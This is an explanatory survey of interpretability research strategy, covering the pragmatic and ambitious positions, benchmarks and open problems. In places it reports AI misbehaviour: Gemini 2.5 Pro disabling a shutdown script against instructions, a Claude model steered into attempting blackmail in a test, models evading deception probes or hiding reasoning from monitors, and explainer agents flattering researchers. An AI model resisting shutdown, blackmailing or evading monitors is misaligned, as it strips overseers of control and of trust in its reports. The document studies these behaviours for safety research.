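Anthropic learned something important about a perfect safety score by suppressing a few directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although nobody had worked out how the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used that experiment as its leading example when it announced a change of strategy on 1 December 2025. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now wanted to choose problems that matter for safety and understand networks only as well as it needed to solve them. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's research on weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of full understanding the same month. Researchers call the DeepMind team's position pragmatic interpretability and Gao's ambitious interpretability.

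### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the change partly to progress in AI. Models had begun to show behaviours that safety researchers had discussed only as hypotheticals, so there was more to investigate directly. The team also thought that interpretability's useful results had come from very incomplete explanations, and that near-complete reverse engineering still looked far off. It had improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the standard metrics but had not shown what they were useful for.

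A project under the new approach begins with a goal that matters for safety, called a "North Star", and a proxy task that researchers can attempt on current models. The team asks whether success on the task would make it more confident of progress towards the goal. Lowering SAE reconstruction error fails this test, but the auditing game passes because someone who can find an objective planted in a model has at least some reason to expect to find one that arose by itself.

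The team also allows research that starts from curiosity, but researchers must explore a realistic setting for a fixed period and then show that their findings help with some task, which they may choose afterwards. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working, and advises against extending a fruitless search more than once. It wants a stronger justification for research on toy networks or GPT-2 small, because a finding there may be a quirk of a model too unlike current ones. Research on the addition networks and the name-choosing circuit would need this justification.

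Researchers should then start with the methods that take the least effort, even if these don't involve the model's internals. The team's example is an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems one at a time by typing commands. The model learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

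This was a causal test of the prompt, not of any internal part of the model. The team wanted to know whether the behaviour had a harmless explanation, and the test answered that question. But the test depended on the model writing down the relevant reasoning, and the researchers would have had fewer clues if it had reasoned silently.

The team accepts that its approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It does not want ambitious research to stop, but it thinks the next researcher choosing a project should usually pick a pragmatic one.

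### Gao's case for full understanding

Writing in a personal capacity, Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic understanding can separate hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. For example, a model may behave well because its aims are good, or because it is scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them). Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each run yields little information, and the programmer can build up a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

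Partial understanding can sometimes do this too. Anthropic's researchers ruled out a late reversal of the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku by checking where certain attention heads attended, without fully explaining how the model assesses harm. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports Gao's position better. The researchers could not rule out that a direction for recognising tests also helped the model notice wrongdoing, a question that a complete account of the direction would have settled.

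Gao's other main argument is about future models, which will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on a new kind of model, or at least recognise the conditions under which it will fail. Gao likens using a method without this knowledge to changing a program's settings at random until a fault disappears, with no way to tell when it will return.

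Google DeepMind's team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models if they arrive soon, and that much ambitious research doesn't transfer to new models either. The small addition networks partly support the second point, since changing the attention was enough to replace one algorithm with another. But Gao's argument does not require every circuit to recur. Researchers who understood small models thoroughly might discover some recurring patterns and use them to build better tools. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2.

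A supporter of Gao's position added that using a warning signal can have side effects. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that sets off a deception probe least often, that version may deceive less, or it may represent deception in a way the probe cannot detect. Training directly against the probe would make the second outcome more likely. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to see that the model now represented deception differently and correct the cause. No large model is fully understood, so no experiment has tested this on one.

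### Whether full understanding is possible

Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition and may not be achievable. A critic who commented on the essay pressed the point by trying successively weaker definitions:

1. **A person can answer any question about the model.** The critic considers this impossible, because a model absorbs a great deal of detail from the world and no person could hold it all.
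2. **A person can answer any one question, given enough time.** To be certain of the answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it.
3. **A person can give an answer that is well supported but not certain.** Self-repair and heads that suppress the right answer make even this difficult. The critic also asked why anyone would still call such a goal ambitious.

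The same critic liked most of the research that Gao defends and thought much of it was more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different systems. But the critic objected to the reasoning that something is worth pursuing because it would be valuable if it were possible.

A definition of understanding does not have to involve a person. The Alignment Research Center's standard for its AlgZoo networks requires an estimate of accuracy as good as one from sampling. This standard is precise enough to show failure, and it avoids the critic's first objection. But an algorithm that meets it may still leave people unable to answer questions about the model.

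Even a complete list of features would leave a problem that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, investigate at Anthropic. They start from the hope of reading a network as one reads a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. The natural place to look is in the weights. If one feature writes to the running total along direction $d_s$ and another reads from it along direction $r_t$, the direct effect of the first on the second is a "virtual weight":

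$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot r_t$$

Features that share too small a space get virtual weights whether or not the model has any use for those weights. For example, if three features $A$, $B$ and $C$ write to two neurons in directions 120 degrees apart, and a later feature reads along the direction of $A$, the virtual weight from $A$ is 1 and those from $B$ and $C$ are −0.5. A researcher who read only the weights might conclude that the model uses $B$ to suppress the later feature, although the −0.5 is a by-product of fitting three features into two neurons.

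Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To identify them, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each virtual weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or hurts. If researchers could recognise interference weights reliably, they could delete them and might be left with a sparse network that is much easier to read. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Those connections may be interference, but the fact that they were not used in a sample does not prove that they never matter.

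### Metrics, proxy tasks and the risk of drift

Google DeepMind's team wants proxy tasks because researchers can easily fool themselves. Gao replies that ambitious research has good tests of its own, and proposes two:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to estimate its activations, and put the estimates into the model. If the explanation is good, performance should not suffer.
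- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers apply causal scrubbing or a stricter successor. Performance should again survive.

According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that researchers can devise. Such tests cannot show which of two methods is better, so Gao recommends starting with weaker tests and moving to stricter ones as methods improve. This creates an incentive problem, because a researcher who explains the same behaviour as an earlier paper, but under a much stricter test, may appear to have achieved nothing new. Gao therefore wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

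As evidence of progress, Gao compares the name-choosing circuit, whose 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, with circuits in a weight-sparse transformer, where about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the general training data rather than over prompts for the same task. Gao acknowledges that it is harder to compare a model trained to be sparse with an ordinary one, but guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

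Proxy tasks can go wrong much as metrics can. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes an admission such as "I should lie now". Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a test come with such an admission, so the detector catches 95 per cent of them. If a more strategic model makes the admission in only 5 of 100 cases, the detector catches 5 per cent, and further improvement on the original test would not help. The team therefore advises researchers to look regularly for ways that progress on a task could fail to serve its goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

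Gao likewise expects researchers to find flaws in the metrics and replace them, so both sides accept that any measure can mislead. They disagree more about what to measure. A circuit that passes causal scrubbing may not help anyone make a model safer, while a steering method can help with an audit even if it explains little. The positions still overlap, because the team accepts a correct, falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the predicted phenomenon matters for safety. The prediction about brackets in sparse models has this form, but brackets have little to do with safety.

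Neither kind of measure may help much in finding a breakthrough. A critic of the pragmatic position remarked that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries by working backwards from practical benefits, especially benefits expected within ten years. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that a series of partial measures could greatly reduce the risk from AI. The Google DeepMind team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They expect the field to do too much of it anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most.

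### Anthropic moves towards present-day safety

Anthropic's interpretability team had also been pursuing full understanding, aiming to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more practical target. He wrote that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

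On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies what it calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction, without necessarily tracing every component.

One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants to develop monitors that read activations directly, and to test how well they work. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, the method that took the fewest resources was reading the model's reasoning, which isn't possible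 when a model doesn't write it down.

Another reason is the growing number of incidents that need explaining. Anthropic also wants to know in advance how training will shape a model. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A good score on a behavioural test in one of those contexts could be little evidence of how the model behaves in others.

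The change is consistent with Amodei's target, which is to detect problems and never required a complete explanation of a model. Research planned to produce results within 6 to 18 months of December 2026 should do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it could arrive in time. But it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded. Auditors can count how many planted problems they find in a test model, but nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real one, so nobody knows what "most" of them would be.

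The move brings Anthropic closer to Google DeepMind, although their working methods differ. The pragmatic team describes Lindsey's approach as choosing an interesting question or behaviour and trying many techniques until an explanation emerges. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for checking the result, but not very helpful along the way. The team thinks Lindsey's group is unusually good at this kind of exploration, and doubts that most researchers could safely relax the team's rules as much. Not all of Anthropic's research has become practical, since the study of interference weights appeared as recently as August.

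OpenAI has also turned to interpretability for practical help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire, the company behind the recent work on neurons, as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce and METR. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

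Goodfire's independence also matters, because a company that might be sold to OpenAI has a financial interest in OpenAI's good opinion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

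### Critics from outside the field

Some critics doubt that mechanisms are the right thing to study. In a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions. They say there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study patterns spread across the whole network than its individual parts.

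The argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour. A large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, too many for anyone to follow, but a complex system can still contain simple parts. Refusal in several chat models, for example, depended largely on a single direction, which is also the kind of network-wide pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying. Cammarata replies more optimistically that if most neurons have understandable roles, AI agents could study neurons and circuits directly at a scale that people could not manage. That would overcome a shortage of labour, but someone would still have to combine millions of descriptions into an account that predicts what the model does.

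Räuker and colleagues made a different complaint in 2022, that the field had produced little of practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar charge against some of its authors' own work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists that essay and the article by Hendrycks and Hiscott among the critiques of the approach, and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. With so few people, a decision by one or two large teams can noticeably change what the field studies.

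Christopher Potts of Stanford answered the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Studies he co-wrote provide evidence for both sides. AxBench, in which prompting outperformed SAEs, supports the sceptics. But in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a causal method usually predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than simpler methods did. The mechanisms behind those tasks were already partly known, so the result is stronger evidence that causal explanations are useful than that one can be found for every task.

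### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious positions as two of six research orientations, which can overlap. The other four differ mainly in what they study or who does the explaining:

- **Developmental interpretability** studies how a model's representations and abilities form during training. One of its tools, the local learning coefficient, measures a model's effective complexity and can distinguish two models with the same training loss.
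- **Interpretability across time** also studies training, but in order to predict bad behaviour and prevent it. For example, researchers have found that activations measured before further training can predict how well aligned a model will be afterwards.
- **Introspective interpretability** trains a model to explain itself. The explanations are easy to obtain but may be invented, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, so researchers have to check them against interventions.
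- **Automated interpretability** uses software and AI agents to find and describe features or circuits. It can cover far more of a model than people can, but the same error may then affect thousands of descriptions.

The table gives the survey's ratings of all six.

| Orientation | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Short | High | Medium |
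| Ambitious | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Ambitious interpretability is rated highly for what a complete explanation would offer, but researchers have come close to one only for very small networks.

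Many projects fit more than one row. Researchers who build weight-sparse transformers pursue the ambitious goal through a practical change to the model's design. Goodfire used automation in its study of neurons to test whether a whole model might be understandable. Anthropic's new programme is pragmatic in its work on monitoring and incidents, but its interest in how training shapes behaviour belongs under interpretability across time. The work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is also hard to classify, because the model that describes activations in words starts as a copy of the model it describes.

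Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work to teams that need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to those who want to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They consider how to divide money and people among the six an open question that technical results alone cannot settle. The choice depends largely on when dangerous systems arrive. One supporter of Gao's position considers a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A team that expects to need answers within 18 months has good reason to choose differently, even if it agrees about which explanation would be best.

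## Open problems and how far they have been solved

Sharkey and colleagues published a long list of unsolved problems in January 2025, grouped into methods, applications, and social and institutional questions. Barez and colleagues listed seven at the end of their November 2026 survey. Most of the 2025 problems remain open, but researchers have made much more progress on some than on others.

### What moved between the two lists

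| Problem in the 2025 list | Group | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into meaningful parts | Methods | Some progress: more candidate methods, no agreement |
| Testing explanations | Methods | Some progress: a shared benchmark, no accepted standard |
| Automating the research | Methods | Much progress, but checking lags behind |
| Monitoring and auditing | Applications | Much progress: in use before releases and after incidents |
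| Controlling behaviour | Applications | Some progress: edits do less unintended damage |
| Predicting behaviour | Applications | Some progress where the mechanism is known; proofs for large models remain out of reach |
| Learning what models have discovered | Applications | Absent from the 2026 list |
| Studying models other than transformers | Applications | Little progress |
| Using interpretability in regulation | Institutional | Little progress |

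Sharkey and colleagues treated how to divide a network into parts as a central problem. They cited a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Weight-sparse training and single neurons have since become serious alternatives to SAEs, but researchers still disagree about which parts to study.

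The institutional questions have seen the least progress. In 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks and government rules rarely specified how anyone would use knowledge of a model's mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues also warned about exaggeration. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the difficulty of seeing how models reach their conclusions. They call that claim false, and it is still false. All seven problems in the newer list, by Barez and colleagues, are technical or conceptual, although their survey gives regulators some advice elsewhere.

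The newer list also treats proxies as a separate problem. An SAE or a transcoder serves as a proxy for part of a model, but it may produce similar outputs in a different way. The original model may therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy. Barez and colleagues suggest training proxies to respond to interventions as the original does. They would also like a mathematical limit on how much the two can differ internally when the reconstruction is good.

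Models may also learn to resist inspection, for example by spreading a computation over many parts. Even if researchers understood perfectly how a model refuses requests, they would still have to decide which requests it should refuse.

### Judging an explanation

In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained how small networks learn group operations, such as addition modulo 113. Their explanation used matrices that stand for the elements of a group. A year later, Stander and colleagues explained the same behaviour with cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. Both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study then found that each explanation was partly right, and that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

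Barez and colleagues propose to judge explanations on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, other settings or reworded inputs? |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
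| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? |

They give formulas for each. Let $M$ be the model's average score on the behaviour. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without the parts}}}{M_{\text{full model}}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{parts alone}}}{M_{\text{full model}}}$$

If the full model scores 10, the model without the circuit scores 2 and the circuit alone scores 9, necessity is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.9. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the behaviour as a share of its total effect on this and other behaviours. If ablating the circuit also lowers the score on an unrelated task by 8 points, specificity is 0.5, and the circuit probably does something more general than its label describes. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically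 explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

The framework's last dimension would be measured by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation. If 70 per cent of predictions are right with it and 62 per cent without it, the explanation raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. Such studies are slow and expensive. The framework also leaves open how to choose between a more stable explanation and a more complete one.

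Philosophy of science offers some help with that choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is being hard to vary, which means that small changes make the explanation worse. They measure this with

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Take logarithms to base 2 and measure complexity in bits. An explanation of 40 bits that gives the data a probability of $2^{-10}$ scores −50. Suppose someone adds an exception that costs 6 bits and raises the probability to $2^{-8}$. The score falls to −54, so the exception isn't worth making. In practice, different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the field to define simplicity more clearly.

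Methods for finding explanations are easier to compare, because researchers can test them on the same tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find the activations holding a given variable. The tasks include choosing a name, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. The ordinary models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a private test set prevents participants from tuning their methods to the answers.

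Each circuit method has to supply circuits of several sizes. The benchmark scores their faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under $f$ as the circuits grow, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between $f$ and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit without the negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, might have an $f$ of 1.3. That would raise its CPR, but CMD would count the extra 0.3 as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

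The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each part's effect from how the model responded to tiny changes or learned which parts to switch off. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables, while SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. Mueller and colleagues take these clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

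*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition in which four teams entered ten methods. On the name task in GPT-2, a combination of four methods raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43. But good results did not always carry over to other models. One new method had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. The only team in the variable track made large gains, partly by using non-linear maps. A flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, so such gains are convincing only if they hold on new inputs.

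The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to use a known circuit, so they can check whether a method finds it. Arad and colleagues list five versions of attribution, the approach based on tiny changes. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 for telling the circuit's real connections from the others. The worst had 0.71, although on ordinary models it had the highest or joint highest CPR among the older methods in 7 of 11 comparisons. One artificial model is weak evidence, but a method may well find circuits that perform well without finding the right connections.

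A benchmark also can't capture criticism that arrives after publication. Replications, failed experiments and objections often end up in chat servers and forum posts, where few later readers find them. Lan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the field build a public platform for continuous review, where anyone could add results or comments to a study at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, as biologists did when they agreed on what every report of a microarray experiment, which measures gene activity, must contain. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if one experiment failed, readers could see which claims were in doubt.

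Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Getting enough people to take part may be a bigger difficulty, since only four teams entered the 2025 competition.

The problem of judging explanations would be solved if independent teams could apply agreed tests to rival explanations and reach the same verdict. Teams would also have to be able to use the tests to identify the right explanation in models whose mechanism was already known, including models not built for a single task.

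### From an explanation to control

A developer may have a well-tested explanation and still not know what to change. ROME, a method for editing single facts, starts by searching for where the model retrieves the fact. Researchers add noise to the prompt until the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. They edit the weights of the layer whose restored activations do most to recover the answer.

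In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether searching for where a model stores a fact helps identify the best layer to edit. The search results did not predict the best layer, and edits could succeed at layers where the search had not located the fact. Earlier researchers had often treated a successful edit at the suggested place as confirmation of the search result. Such an edit does not show that edits work better where the search signal is stronger, that the change requires an edit in that place, or that no other place would be better.

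For example, suppose layer 6 adds 4 points to the score of "Paris" and layer 15 adds nothing. If a developer edits layer 15 so that it adds 6 points to "Rome", the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", although layer 15 never held the original fact.

Editing has improved since then. Barez and colleagues report that two newer methods, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, do much less damage to a model's other abilities than ROME did. Both methods draw on findings about how activations represent knowledge, so interpretability research has helped, though not by finding a single place where knowledge is stored. Steering is less reliable, because a direction that researchers extract from one set of examples often works worse on related tasks, and developers get no warning when it stops working.

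A related problem is that features with almost identical descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic published preliminary work on this in May 2026. For example, the question "What is the color of grass?" activates two of a model's features for green. Both respond to similar texts and raise the scores of similar words, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

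The two features influence different later features. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects mostly to features for hex codes, the strings of digits that specify colours in web pages. The researchers therefore expected the second feature to matter for a question about the hex value of green. When they inhibited that feature, the model's answer changed from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

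They then put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. If the right feature comes in position $r$ among $n$ features, the score is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
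| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were only slightly better than guessing, and the connections helped modestly. Claude Haiku 4.5 has several features for desperation, and the method also identified one whose connections concerned acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering towards this feature, but none of the other candidates, made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario.

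The test covered only ten groups, which the researchers chose because they contained features that were hard to tell apart. Stronger evidence would come from behaviours that nobody had studied before. Before changing anything, researchers would have to use their explanation to name the best part to change and list the side effects. Their choice would also have to work better than one found by trying many parts and keeping whichever works.

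### Longer outputs and automated analysis

Another problem on the 2025 list is moving from single predictions to long outputs. This takes a lot of compute because an exact test needs a separate run for each part. Ablating 100,000 neurons one at a time at each of 500 positions would take 50 million runs. Approximations that estimate every effect at once need much less compute but are sometimes inaccurate.

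Longer outputs also create feedback, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input. An intervention that changes the tenth word therefore changes the input for every word after it. The original and altered answers may soon differ so much that comparing them word by word makes no sense. Anthropic's features that average over a whole conversation turn make long texts easier to handle, but they lose detail.

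Newer model designs add difficulties. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching one layer can change which experts the later layers select, and this effect is hard to separate from that of the patched information. Text diffusion models fill in many positions at a time, so there is no single next word to explain.

Automated systems first wrote descriptions of single features. Newer agents also explain circuits, choose their own experiments and test corrections. Barez and colleagues warn that a model writing the descriptions may repeat one mistake many times, report only its successes, or write what it infers the researcher wants to hear. If developers use the descriptions to improve the model that writes them, the errors can reinforce themselves.

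Barez and colleagues propose several safeguards. Human experts would review a random sample of explanations, for example 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the software had flagged. Several models would describe the same feature, and any disagreement would trigger a review. Auditors would plant misleading features to see whether they fooled the system. Regulators would treat an explanation as a hypothesis until it had passed a human or causal check.

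A 5 per cent sample is good for estimating an error rate but poor at catching any particular error. If 1 per cent of a million descriptions are wrong, reviewers will read 50,000 descriptions and see about 500 of the 10,000 mistakes. They have a 95 per cent chance of missing a mistake about the one feature that matters. Sending every description that mentions a danger to an expert would help, but it would miss dangerous features whose descriptions don't mention the danger.

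Interpretability tools also have to give an agent some advantage over testing a model's behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents with current tools, including one that answers questions about activations, did not clearly outperform agents that only ran behavioural tests. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a benefit from their descriptions of activations, so the advantage may depend on the tool and the task.

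In the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Fazl Barez, the survey's lead author, proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. For example, a doctor might ask why a model suspects iron deficiency, learn that it relied on what is common in the patient's age group, and reply that this patient is an exception. An agent would then find the cause of the error and permanently edit the model.

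This is still only a plan, and permanent edits carry a risk. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suspects a lung infection. Barez says the model should have given more weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, so an edit that made the model favour harmless explanations could endanger later patients.

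To solve the problem of scale, an automated system would have to find the causes of behaviour over a whole task and have a known error rate, measured separately for the features that matter most. It would also have to find more than an agent that uses the same computing power on behavioural tests alone.

### Concepts without human names

Automated descriptions depend on ordinary language having words for what a model represents. Sharkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it does. Models perform some tasks that people cannot, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, and may rely on concepts that nobody has needed before. People also tend to see familiar concepts in the evidence. In a study of BERT, annotators interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

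In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should create new words, some to teach human concepts to models and others to name the models' own concepts for people. A useful word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they gave a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

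Both words worked, though they named length and variety, which people already understand. The demonstrations therefore support the part of the proposal about teaching models but provide little evidence that people could learn a concept that originated in a model.

Even with a new word, it would still be difficult to decide what a feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes something represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. If every cat-shaped thing in the data is a cat, the feature's activations fit both descriptions. A researcher could test the difference by showing the model a statue of a cat, but someone has to think of that distinction first, and for other features the distinction may be one that people have no word for.

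The number of concepts is uncertain too. Depending on its settings, an SAE may find one broad feature or split it into several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this splitting as a fault because they expect a single correct list of concepts. But if Williams and colleagues are right that a network need not have one correct division into parts, a model could have several good lists. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or expect only one.

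Words may not be the only way to share a concept. A grandmaster who has learned a chess concept from AlphaZero can show this by choosing better moves. Most features of a language model have no such obvious test, but people could try to predict the model's answers instead. A new concept, learned from a word or from examples, would have become part of human language in the way that matters for interpretability if the people who learned it agreed on when it applied and predicted the model's answers to unfamiliar questions better than people with only the existing vocabulary.
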